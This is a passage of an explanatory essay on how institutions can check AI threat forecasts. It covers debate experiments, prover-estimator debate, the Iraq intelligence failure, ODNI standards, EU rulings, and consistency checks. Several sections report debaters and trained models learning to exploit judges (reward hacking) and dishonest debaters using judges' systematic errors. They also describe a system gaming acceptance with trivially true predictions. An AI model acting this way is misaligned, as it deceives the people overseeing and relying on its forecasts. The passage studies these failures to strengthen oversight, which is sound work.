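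The same experiment found no benefit when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, partly because GPT-4 was poor at defending wrong answers and at finding useful quotations. Khan and colleagues (2024) got better results with language models as debaters, again using texts that the judge couldn't see. They found that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Selecting for persuasiveness can therefore help people find the truth when there is an opponent and the quotations are reliable, whereas approval training without an opponent made the truth harder to find.

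Kenton and colleagues then tried nine sets of questions, with weaker language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but consultancy is easy to beat because the researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge answering alone is a more demanding comparison, and debate clearly beat it only when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. Even then, debate did no better than letting the judge read the article. In mathematics, science and logic, where the debaters and the judge had the same information, debate gave the judge little or no advantage.

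In another test, the AI chose which side to argue. Judges who heard only that AI believed it equally often whether it had chosen correctly or not. When a second AI argued against it, they accepted somewhat fewer of its right answers but rejected many more of its wrong ones. This would help the dam's operators if most alarms are false, because each false alarm they reject saves water worth $40 million.

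### Judges who start with the wrong belief

The judges in the reading experiments had no strong opinion about the answer before the debate started, unlike engineers who look at the data and see no danger. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, therefore studied whether debate corrects mistaken beliefs. The experiments involved 507 people and 100 questions about unfamiliar science and technology. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to pick the wrong account of US aviation policy in the 1970s.

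Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. The debaters had no text that the human participants couldn't see. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = .028). In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but participants became more confident.

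This result is encouraging, but weaker than the 16-point rise suggests. The debate group started below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen to about 50% if everyone had ignored the debate and tossed a coin. The percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, and 53 out of 92 is not significantly better than chance. The gap between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance. When the last question was about a related claim instead of the one debated, 58.4% got it right, which was not significantly above chance either.

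Carro and colleagues found that combining judges' answers into group votes weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with other judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Confident answers were more often right. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 74.0% of those in which people rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A dam's operators could have several engineers read a debate separately and then vote.

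Developers who train models with debate would mostly use AI judges, as they do in prover-verifier games. The table shows how the debates affected judges that had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
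| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these models could already answer the questions correctly, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy. Gemma, a small model, ended up scoring close to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not so weak that it can't follow their arguments. However, they did not systematically vary the gap in ability between judge and debaters, and people benefited from debate even though they presumably faced the largest gap.

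Using a panel of AI judges doesn't necessarily fix this. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers told some judges to start from a true belief and others from a false one. During discussion, 16.5% of judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer, while 8.6% of those in a wrong minority adopted it. Panels of different models with different personas did better, with 11.1% giving up the right answer and 27.8% adopting it.

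### Training AIs to debate

None of these experiments used debaters trained on the judge's verdicts. Such training adds the risk of reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of giving better answers.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared two ways of training a Gemini model on mathematics problems, both using a weaker model as the judge. When the judge only graded the answers, the model soon learned to exploit it. When a critic argued against each answer, the judge stayed accurate throughout training, and the model solved more problems. However, unless the researchers constrained the model and the critic, the method risked failing because the critic could also learn to exploit the judge.

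Other work from 2026 has found similarly mixed results. Carro and colleagues cite Wells and colleagues, whose debaters became more accurate in mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. They also cite a theoretical paper by Voudouris and colleagues, which shows that a dishonest debater may be able to win if the judge makes systematic errors. For example, if engineers always overestimate the danger of cracks and underestimate that of wet ground, a dishonest debater can steer every argument towards cracks and may beat an opponent who is right.

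Researchers know the correct answers in mathematics, so they can detect a debater that exploits its judges' habits. In threat forecasting, a debater that exploits the engineers' habits would look like one that has learned to explain itself well.

### A flaw that nobody can locate

Even a careful judge can fail if the honest AI can't say where the other side went wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

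Suppose a seepage pattern has almost always meant a cavity somewhere in the foundation. Both AIs recognise the pattern, but neither can tell where the cavity is. One of them argues that the foundation is sound by dividing it into 1,000 blocks and claiming that each is solid. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest AI can say that there must be a cavity, but not which block to drill. If the engineers drill one at random, they have a 99.9% chance of finding solid rock, and they would have to drill 950 to have a 95% chance of finding the cavity.

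Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a 2,048-bit number that a quick test shows isn't prime, although nobody can find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factor below some value and none above it. One of those claims must be wrong, but the honest debater doesn't know which.

A judge might learn to distrust arguments of this form, since failing to find a cavity among 1,000 blocks proves little. But when people debated physics problems, dishonest debaters often built false arguments that looked like honest ones. They would pick a claim that was certainly relevant and had about a 50% chance of being true even if their answer was wrong, argue for it, and repeat this many times. The resulting argument contained a fatal error, but neither debater knew where it was.

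Rejecting every long argument would also reject honest ones, which can be just as long and can also fail if one step is wrong. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano examined, judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to reach the right verdict.

The problem is especially relevant to forecasting. Barnes and Christiano distinguish conclusions a model reaches through step-by-step reasoning from those it reaches by finding patterns in data. Debate is designed to check step-by-step reasoning. An AI trained on records of thousands of dams may be right to give one dam a 60% chance of failing, even if it can't break that judgement into steps an engineer could check. If the opposing AI argues at length for 6%, the first AI may only be able to reply that dams like this one usually fail.

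### Putting a probability on each step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a claim whose estimate it thinks is wrong, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down further. In the last round, a person judges whether the remaining claim is true.

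If the estimator gives that last claim a probability *p*, the prover's reward for the round is

*c* × (*v* − *p*),

where *v* is 1 if the person finds the claim true and 0 if not. The prover sets *c* to 1 if it thinks *p* is too low, −1 if it thinks *p* is too high and 0 if it has no objection. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Earlier rounds work in a similar way, but compare the estimate for each claim with the estimates for its parts.

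In the example of the cavity, the estimator can say that each block has a 99.9% chance of being solid. The prover wants to defend the claim that the foundation is sound, but it gains only by showing that an estimate is wrong, and it doesn't know where the cavity is. If it says 99.9% is too low, it gains 0.001 on 999 blocks out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 on the other. Its average gain is therefore zero, and the estimator has refuted the argument without finding the cavity.

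Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a form of soundness, meaning that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can keep a dishonest prover from gaining much on average. They also proved a form of completeness, meaning that an honest prover can earn a guaranteed reward if it knows the answers to its own smaller claims and its argument is stable. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem by redefining stability.

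An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts create only a small doubt about its conclusion. It is ρ-stable if, when each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, however the errors are related. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority changed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that ρ is 4 in this case. A chain of 100 steps that fails if any one step is wrong has a ρ of 100.

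If an argument isn't stable, the method may reject it even when it is true, so the institution should consider which side has to be the prover. The method may reject sound warnings if the prover is the AI that warns of a collapse, or sound reassurances if the prover is the AI that says the dam is safe. Rejecting a sound reassurance wastes water but leads to fewer deaths than rejecting a sound warning.

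### Can a case built from weak signs be stable?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stability when many pieces of uncertain evidence support a conclusion, as in science and law. The dam with twenty weak signs seems to fit this description, and its figures mostly match their expectation.

Each sign present multiplies the odds of failure by 1.3. A sign is absent at 9% of dams that will fail and 30% of those that won't, so each absent sign multiplies the odds by 0.3. Correcting a reported sign from present to absent therefore multiplies the forecast odds by 0.3/1.3 ≈ 0.23. The forecast changes as follows if some of the twenty reported signs turn out to be absent.

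| Signs present | Risk of failure |
|---|---|
| 20 | 66% |
| 19 | 31% |
| 18 | 9.3% |
| 17 | 2.3% |
| 16 | 0.5% |

The operators break even at 2%, so what matters to them is whether the risk is above 2%. Four of the twenty reports would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that it is, which gives a ρ of 20/4 = 5. A single wrong report would overturn the claim that the risk is above 50%, which gives a ρ of 20. The case for lowering the water is therefore much more stable than the case for the forecast. Debates might work better if they addressed whether the risk justifies the precaution rather than the exact probability.

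The amount of computation the method needs is a more technical obstacle. The estimator has to consider every combination of true and false claims in a round, so the bound on its work includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* claims. That factor is about 10¹⁸ for twenty claims and 4,096 for four, so the prover would have to arrange the signs in small groups and debate one group at a time. Each extra level then multiplies the number of debates needed for a useful training signal by roughly ρ, so three levels would take on the order of 125 debates if ρ is 5 and 8,000 if it is 20.

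The harder problem is the assumption that the signs are independent. If one wet winter caused all twenty, they should count for about as much as one sign, and the risk is 1.3%, too low to justify lowering the water. The argument is still stable, because a 5% doubt about independence adds only about a 5% doubt about the conclusion. But at the end of the debate a person must decide whether the signs are independent, and the theorem assumes that person's answer is correct. Without records of many similar dams, the engineers can't check that answer.

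### When AI forecasters read each other's reasons

None of these debate experiments asked for a forecast. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested a more cooperative exchange on 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. Three AIs each made a forecast, read all three forecasts and the reasons for them, and then revised their own. The researchers scored the median forecast by its log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. As with the Brier score, lower is better.

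| Group | Log loss before | Log loss after | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same background information | 0.501 | 0.481 | .017 |
| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | .18 |
| Copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | .14 |
| Copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | .72 |

The one significant improvement, about 4%, is like raising the typical probability given to the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. It would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four groups. The AIs saw each other's probabilities as well as their reasons, so the gain may have come from moving towards the other forecasts rather than from the reasons. Background information didn't improve the forecasts, which may be why AIs with different information gained little by sharing it. The experiment is therefore a weak test of the theory that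 rationales help forecasters by revealing which evidence is new.

The results for copies of one model, though not significant, suggest a problem with debate. Irving and colleagues recommend using the same model for both sides, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. But two copies are likely to miss the same things. If the model has never learned that a certain clay weakens when wet, neither copy will mention it. Using different models makes it more likely that one will raise a point the other misses, but also that one will be better at arguing.

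### When no document settles the question

Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. In the reading experiments, debaters could reveal the parts of the story that mattered. Debaters arguing about a dam can likewise reveal maintenance logs, gauge readings and sonar images. But no document gives the probability that the dam will fail, and if operators lower the water, nobody finds out whether it would have failed.

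Debaters might try to get round this by describing how the future could unfold. Suppose one AI describes ten events that lead to a collapse, starting with heavy rain and a jammed gate, each with a 30% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. No single step is implausible enough to attack, but the chance of the whole sequence is 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.0006%. The opponent can describe another plausible sequence in which the dam survives. The engineers then know that both outcomes are possible, but not how likely each is. Irving and colleagues noticed that this problem arises with any process that involves chance, and left open how a debate should handle it.

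A debate is worth more to the operators when the engineers judge it more accurately. Suppose again that one alarm in fifty is real, and that the engineers judge real and false alarms equally well. If they are right 84% of the time, as the judges in Michael and colleagues' debates were, the chance that an accepted alarm is real rises from 2% to 9.7%, and the debates are worth about $1.3 billion for every fifty alarms. If they are right 57.6% of the time, as people were in Carro and colleagues' experiment, the chance rises only to 2.7%, and the debates are worth about $300 million. The engineers' accuracy is likely to be closer to 84% when the two AIs disagree about what the records contain, and closer to 57.6% when the AIs disagree about what the records imply.

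## What happened when governments required reasons for threat forecasts?

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies forecast that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. They gave their reasons, and agencies that disagreed recorded their objections in the same document. Congress authorised the use of force that month, and a US-led coalition invaded in March 2003. Investigators then searched the country and concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons programme since 1991.

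The document was a National Intelligence Estimate, which sums up the intelligence agencies' views on a question. The agencies also judged with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, and thought it probably had a stockpile of chemical ones. The president later set up the WMD Commission to find out what had gone wrong. Its *Case Study* concluded that these judgements were all wrong, and that analysts could have known how weak much of the evidence was.

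The Senate Intelligence Committee acknowledged in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) that skilful analysis can turn out completely wrong and careless analysis completely right, so its staff tried to disregard post-war discoveries until they had reviewed the pre-war evidence. Even so, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the committee concluded that the information available before the war had weighed against the intelligence estimate's main nuclear argument.

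### The aluminium tubes

That argument was about Iraq's attempts to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. The Department of Energy, which has the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were more likely to be for 81-millimetre artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the Energy Department.

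This was unusually easy to check. In 1996, Iraq had told international inspectors that it made such rockets from tubes of the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions. The Energy Department had circulated the measurements in August 2001. But the Army's weapons analysts advised that the tubes' walls were too thick for rockets without knowing the dimensions of Iraq's own rockets. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the CIA refused in September 2002, saying it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

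Other evidence failed equally simple checks. The estimate cited the price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of the purchase's importance, but a US manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a less precise version. Documents about a supposed sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq reached the US embassy in Rome days after the estimate came out. They mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA did not examine the documents properly for months, but the International Atomic Energy Agency recognised them as forgeries as soon as it reviewed them.

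The CIA also put too much weight on the fact, accepted by every agency, that Iraq *could* use the tubes in centrifuges. Many analysts took this as evidence that it would. But the strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely Iraq was to order these tubes for one purpose than for the other. Suppose that a rocket programme would choose exactly these dimensions 50% of the time and a centrifuge programme 5% of the time. An analyst who began 80% sure that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges should then drop to about 29%, even though the tubes would work in both.

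Readers of the classified estimate could see that experts disagreed, but they had little help in deciding whom to believe. In an earlier assessment, the CIA acknowledged that "some" analysts thought the tubes were for rockets, but added that the Army's analysts, whom it called the "national experts" on conventional weapons, considered this highly unlikely. The Army's analysts had not looked up the dimensions of Iraq's rockets. The Energy Department also weakened its own dissent by agreeing, on different and weaker evidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. One of its analysts later conceded that the department had not wanted to say otherwise before the war, but denied that there had been political pressure.

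### Curveball

The judgement about biological weapons depended almost entirely on an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. Between January 2000 and September 2001, US military intelligence circulated almost 100 reports of his false claims that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons.

A foreign intelligence service was handling Curveball and would not let the Americans question him, but CIA analysts checked some of what he said. His descriptions were detailed, contractors found that the design he described worked, and some of the buildings were where he said they were. But someone who knew the sites could have passed these checks while inventing what went on there. A CIA operations officer made this argument at a heated meeting in December 2002, and lost to an analyst who cited the detail and technical accuracy of Curveball's reports.

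Curveball described trailers moving along a route at one site, but satellite images showed a wall across it. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites. They also dismissed Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story. They had some reason to be suspicious, because after the 1991 Gulf War they had discovered that Iraq's hidden weapons programme was much larger than they had thought. But if analysts would expect to see a wall whether or not the factories existed, then seeing no wall could not have supported Curveball's story either. The WMD Commission concluded that analysts had built a theory that almost nothing could disprove.

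The estimate made it hard for readers to notice any of this. It attributed the claim about mobile factories to several sources and described Curveball as credible, which apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible. The other sources had each supplied a single report, and five months before the estimate, military intelligence had issued a notice that one of them was a fabricator. Secretary of State Colin Powell used the claims in a speech to the United Nations in February 2003, and nobody had told him about the doubts.

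### Who could have caught the errors

The public saw even less of the evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reported that the CIA released an unclassified white paper that left out important dissents and caveats. In one place, the paper added threatening language that was not in the classified version. Its readers could not know what was missing. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned* reported that Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee, acknowledged that Congress might not have authorised force if it had been given correct information.

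A bare forecast would not necessarily have served the United States better. Because the CIA gave the tubes as a reason, the Energy Department could dispute it, and investigators could later work out where the analysis had gone wrong. But a thorough check took the Senate committee's staff a year, during which they interviewed more than 200 people and received some 45,000 pages of documents. Congress voted less than two weeks after the estimate appeared. Comparing the tubes with Iraq's known rockets would have been much quicker, but the agencies that most needed to do it were already sure of the answer.

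People study Iraq because the forecast failed so badly. The case shows that false reasons can survive expert scrutiny, but not how often they do. Demands for reasons may have stopped other bad forecasts, which led to no inquiry because no war followed.

### The rules that followed

A 2004 intelligence reform law required that someone in the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) be responsible for the quality of analysis. The office first issued standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007. It revised them in 2015 and approved them again in June 2023, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *IC Analytic Standards*. The ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) cover several of the problems in the Iraq estimate.

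| Problem in 2002 | What analysts must now do |
|---|---|
| Reliance on Curveball was unclear | Describe the quality and credibility of sources, including their access, motives and possible deception |
| Readers couldn't tell how thin the evidence was | Explain the uncertainty in major judgements, including gaps in knowledge |
| Analysts assumed that Iraq was hiding weapons | State assumptions that an argument depends on, and what follows if they are wrong |
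| Evidence for rockets became evidence of a cover story | Assess plausible alternatives, and identify what would make each more or less likely |
| Policymakers got little help in weighing dissent | Consider significant disagreements fully and bring them to readers' attention |

ODNI also assigns numerical ranges to words of probability. "Probably", the word that the agencies used about an Iraqi nuclear weapon, now means 55–80%. Analysts may separately state their confidence, which describes how strong the basis for the judgement is rather than how likely the event is. For example, an analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but a 50% forecast of a coup might rest on one doubtful source and so deserve low confidence. ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers might confuse the two.

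These rules are less strict than an explanation requirement that limits a forecast to what readers can confirm. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to lower the risk of being wrong. The AI system at the dam with twenty weak warning signs could therefore report a 66% risk if it explained what the number depended on, for example that engineers can confirm only five of the signs and that most of the forecast depends on the other fifteen being independent. The engineers still couldn't tell whether 66% was right, but they would know which assumption to investigate.

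A system could also follow the format by describing its sources, listing some alternatives and stating its assumptions, and still forecast poorly because it focused on the wrong assumptions. Accuracy is one of ODNI's nine standards for analysts' reports, but ODNI notes that assessing it requires information that may only become available later. If a precaution succeeds, that information may never become available.

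### Do structured methods make analysts more accurate?

There is little direct evidence that the standards have improved forecasts. Agencies must review their reports against the standards, but van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI rating scale issues abound*, asks whether ODNI's rating scale for these reviews is reliable or valid. A highly rated report may not contain an accurate forecast. In the forecasting tournament that judged some people on process, their combined forecasts were less accurate.

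Researchers have more evidence about the analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique that American and British intelligence agencies teach. The analyst makes a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how consistent each piece is with each hypothesis, from −2 to 2. The analyst adds up only the negative ratings and favours the hypothesis whose total is closest to zero. A hypothesis with four strong points in its favour and one strong point against it scores −2, so it ranks below a hypothesis with one weak point on each side, which scores −1.

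In one experiment, fifty British intelligence analysts had to work out which of four tribes a detained man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common twelve characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. From these figures, researchers could calculate the right probabilities, assuming the characteristics were independent. The researchers randomly assigned half the analysts to learn and use the technique.

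| | With the technique | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between how useful analysts rated clues and how useful they were | .68 | .17 |

Random numbers would have given an average error of 33 points. The first two differences could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the technique does harm, but it also provides no evidence that it improves accuracy. The third difference is clear, with analysts who used the technique much better at identifying which clues mattered. Their probabilities were still no more accurate, so a reader who was impressed by the evidence they named as most important would have trusted their forecasts too much.

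*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) found that, among the same fifty analysts, those who used the technique were less likely to take the tribes' shares of the population into account. This may be because the technique has no step for base rates.

Simple arithmetic helped more than the technique did. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, the average error across both groups fell from 23 points to 15. Averaging all fifty analysts' adjusted answers reduced it to 9. Neither correction required analysts to explain anything. But the task was artificial, because real analysts seldom know how common each clue is under each hypothesis. The technique might help more where the main danger is that nobody considers an alternative.

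The technique would do badly with the twenty weak signs at the dam. Each sign is common both at dams that will fail and at dams that won't, so an engineer would rate it consistent with both outcomes. American guidance tells analysts to treat such evidence as unimportant, and an engineer who followed it would discard all twenty signs and the 66% forecast based on them. The technique also tends to hide overlap between pieces of evidence. A hundred reports from Curveball could fill a hundred rows, as if they were independent. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, note that rating evidence one item at a time discourages analysts from considering how the items depend on each other.

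### Courts that demand reasons

European courts have also required reasons for automated predictions of threats, but mainly so that people can contest decisions about themselves. The leading case concerns an EU law that requires airlines to send passengers' booking data to national authorities. The authorities' software compares the data with police databases and with criteria meant to identify unknown terrorists and other serious criminals. The EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) limited the scheme to what is strictly necessary.

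The law requires authorities to set the criteria in advance. According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, the Court took this to rule out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added that AI's opacity might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged a passenger. That passenger could then lose the right to an effective remedy in court, because it is hard to challenge a suspicion without knowing its basis.

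How much this prohibits is debatable (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A model that engineers train once, freeze and review before use does not change its own criteria, but it could still be too opaque for anyone to explain why it flagged a passenger. It might therefore avoid the Court's first objection but not the second.

Neither objection concerned how accurately self-learning systems predict. The Court did consider accuracy elsewhere in the judgment, noting that human reviewers had rejected at least five in six of the people whom the automated checks identified in 2018 and 2019. But a more accurate system would not have resolved the Court's objection to opacity. Suppose that a fixed rule flags everyone who pays cash for a one-way ticket, and one in 1,000 of them is dangerous, while an opaque system flags people of whom one in five is dangerous. A passenger could easily contest a flag from the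 fixed rule by showing that the ticket was a return. The opaque system would flag far fewer innocent people for each dangerous one it found, but they would have no way to contest the flag.

The District Court of The Hague reached a similar conclusion in February 2020 about SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people could otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection, and didn't automatically tell people that the system had flagged them. The court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough. It did not find that SyRI's predictions were inaccurate, and without the model it could not verify the government's description of how the system worked.

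A later ruling came closer to requiring faithful explanations. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes how a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check, even though her credit score was good. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, clear enough for her to understand which of her data had mattered and how. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. Such an explanation could reveal that the credit agency had her address wrong, but not how often people with her score fail to pay.

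### The EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a more general right to an explanation. It applies to people significantly affected by decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in policing, border control and credit scoring. They can ask the responsible organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

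Under the Act, this right would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest, to the rules that determine which of these systems count as high-risk, but it left the date for Article 86 unchanged. If the classification rules start later than the right that depends on them, it is unclear whether anyone can use the right in the meantime.

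The right would probably not help farmers who lose their irrigation water because of an AI's forecast about a dam. Article 86 exempts safety systems in critical infrastructure, including water supply. The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it gives nobody a right to the reasons behind a forecast like the one about Iraq.

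## What could be demanded other than a convincing explanation?

After their failure over Iraq, US intelligence agencies asked analysts for better explanations. An institution that relies on an AI's forecasts could also ask for other kinds of evidence, some of which don't depend on anyone finding the explanation convincing. These alternatives differ in how much they reduce accuracy and in how easily a persuasive system could exploit them.

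### Binding the forecast to its explanation

An explanation requirement can limit the dam system to reporting the probability supported by the evidence listed in its explanation. Or it can let the system forecast from all its evidence and then attach an explanation. The table compares these two rules for the dam with twenty weak warning signs, of which engineers have time to check five.

| | Bound forecast | Attached explanation |
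|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 3.6% | 66% |
| Accuracy lost | The average squared gap between the two forecasts | None |
| What engineers can confirm | The five signs and the forecast that follows from them | The five signs, but not the forecast |
| How the page can mislead | By leaving out signs of safety | By leaving out signs of safety, or by making an unsupported number sound justified |

Binding limits how far a page can mislead. With five signs, a bound forecast can't exceed 3.6%, however well the system writes about them, whereas an attached explanation could list the same five signs beside a forecast of 66% or 90%. The choice of rule wouldn't affect whether to lower the water, because both forecasts for this dam are above the 2% at which doing so pays for itself. It would affect whether to rebuild the foundation for $400 million, which is worthwhile only if the risk is above 20%.

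The engineers could also ask for both numbers. They would lose no accuracy, and they could see from the gap between 3.6% and 66% how much of the case they were taking on trust. They would then need another way to decide how much to trust the system.

### Letting explanations count only against a forecast

A careless rationale suggests a bad forecast more strongly than a careful rationale suggests a good one. An institution could therefore decide in advance how much weight to give a system's forecasts, and use the rationale only to reduce that weight.

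Suppose the dam system has a good record on other subjects but no record on dams. The engineers decide that its 60% warning will raise their own estimate only from 1% to 2%. If they find a serious error in the rationale, such as a seepage reading from a newly replaced gauge, they return to 1%. If they find none, they stay at 2%, however persuasive the rationale is. Making the rationale more persuasive therefore changes their estimate only if it hides an error.

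Strictly speaking, this rule breaks the laws of probability. If finding an error lowers the estimate, finding none should raise it, because the two estimates, weighted by how often each occurs, must average 2%. If the engineers find errors in 5% of rationales, the estimate for the others should rise only to (2% − 0.05 × 1%)/0.95, or 2.05%. If they find errors in half of them, it should rise to 3%. The rule therefore loses little accuracy when a system seldom makes visible mistakes, but it also catches few errors in that case.

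It could still block a true warning that comes with a bad explanation. The engineers can reduce this risk by asking the system to forecast again without the faulty reading. If the new forecast is 58%, the error had little effect on the original one.

### Predictions that come true before the threat

Engineers can also ask the system what they should see soon if its forecast is right. Suppose it predicts that water pressure under the left end of the dam will rise by at least 10% within ten days. Suppose also that such a rise happens at 80% of dams that go on to fail and at 10% of those that don't.

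A rise in pressure would be eight times as likely at a dam that will fail as at one that won't, so it would multiply the odds of failure by 8. Starting from a 2% risk, or odds of 2 to 98, the engineers would reach odds of 16 to 98, a 14% risk. If the pressure doesn't rise, they should multiply the original odds by 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22, which lowers the risk to about 0.45%. A second successful prediction of the same strength, if independent of the first, would raise the risk from 14% to 57%.

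The engineers don't need to understand how the system arrived at 60%, and the result depends on a gauge rather than on how convincing they find the page. The forecast can also use all twenty weak signs. But a system selected for getting its forecasts accepted would benefit from predicting things that would happen anyway. Suppose it predicts that seepage will increase after rain, which happens at 95% of failing dams and 90% of safe ones. A correct prediction then multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.06. The engineers should therefore take the rate for safe dams from their own records, not from the system.

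Waiting for the result has a cost. Suppose a collapse would cost $2 billion and a tenth of the risk falls within the ten days. The expected loss from waiting is then $4 million if the engineers' estimate of 2% is right, but $120 million if the risk is really 60%. The test also misses one failing dam in five, and some threats give no early sign.

### Checking forecasts against each other

A system's forecasts about related events have to be consistent with each other, and people can check this before the events happen. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed using such checks to find mistakes in judgements that people can't assess individually. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, for example, it has to give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. People don't need to know about football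 to spot a violation.

Suppose the engineers ask the dam system four questions in separate sessions, so that it can't adjust one answer to fit another.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will the dam fail by 30 April? | 60% |
| Is there a cavity in the foundation? | 30% |
| If there is a cavity, will the dam fail? | 80% |
| If there is no cavity, will it fail? | 5% |

The last three answers imply a risk of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 27.5%, not 60%. At least one of the four answers must be wrong, but the engineers can't tell which from the arithmetic. They now have a reason to ask about the cavity, but not yet to keep the water high, because 27.5% is also far above 2%.

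*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested ten rules of this kind and measured each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee from the inconsistent forecasts. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example from the stock market. A model assigned 40% to a small fall in a share price, 38.3% to a small rise, and 81.7% to one or the other, although the first two add up to 78.3%. A bettor could have made about one cent per dollar staked, whatever the share did.

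More consistent models also tend to forecast better. Across the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the rankings by consistency and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. Paleka and colleagues found correlations as high as 0.92 for a rule about conditional probabilities. But for the simplest rule, that the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%, the correlation was 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on another. These comparisons could simply mean that stronger models are better at both tasks.

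The dam's engineers need to know which of one system's forecasts to doubt. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) provides more direct evidence on this. Potash gave seven current models questions with known true probabilities, then compared each direct answer with the one implied by the model's other answers, as in the cavity example. Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large on clearly inconsistent answers as on consistent ones. Part of this is unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth, and the gap is a useful warning for the same reason.

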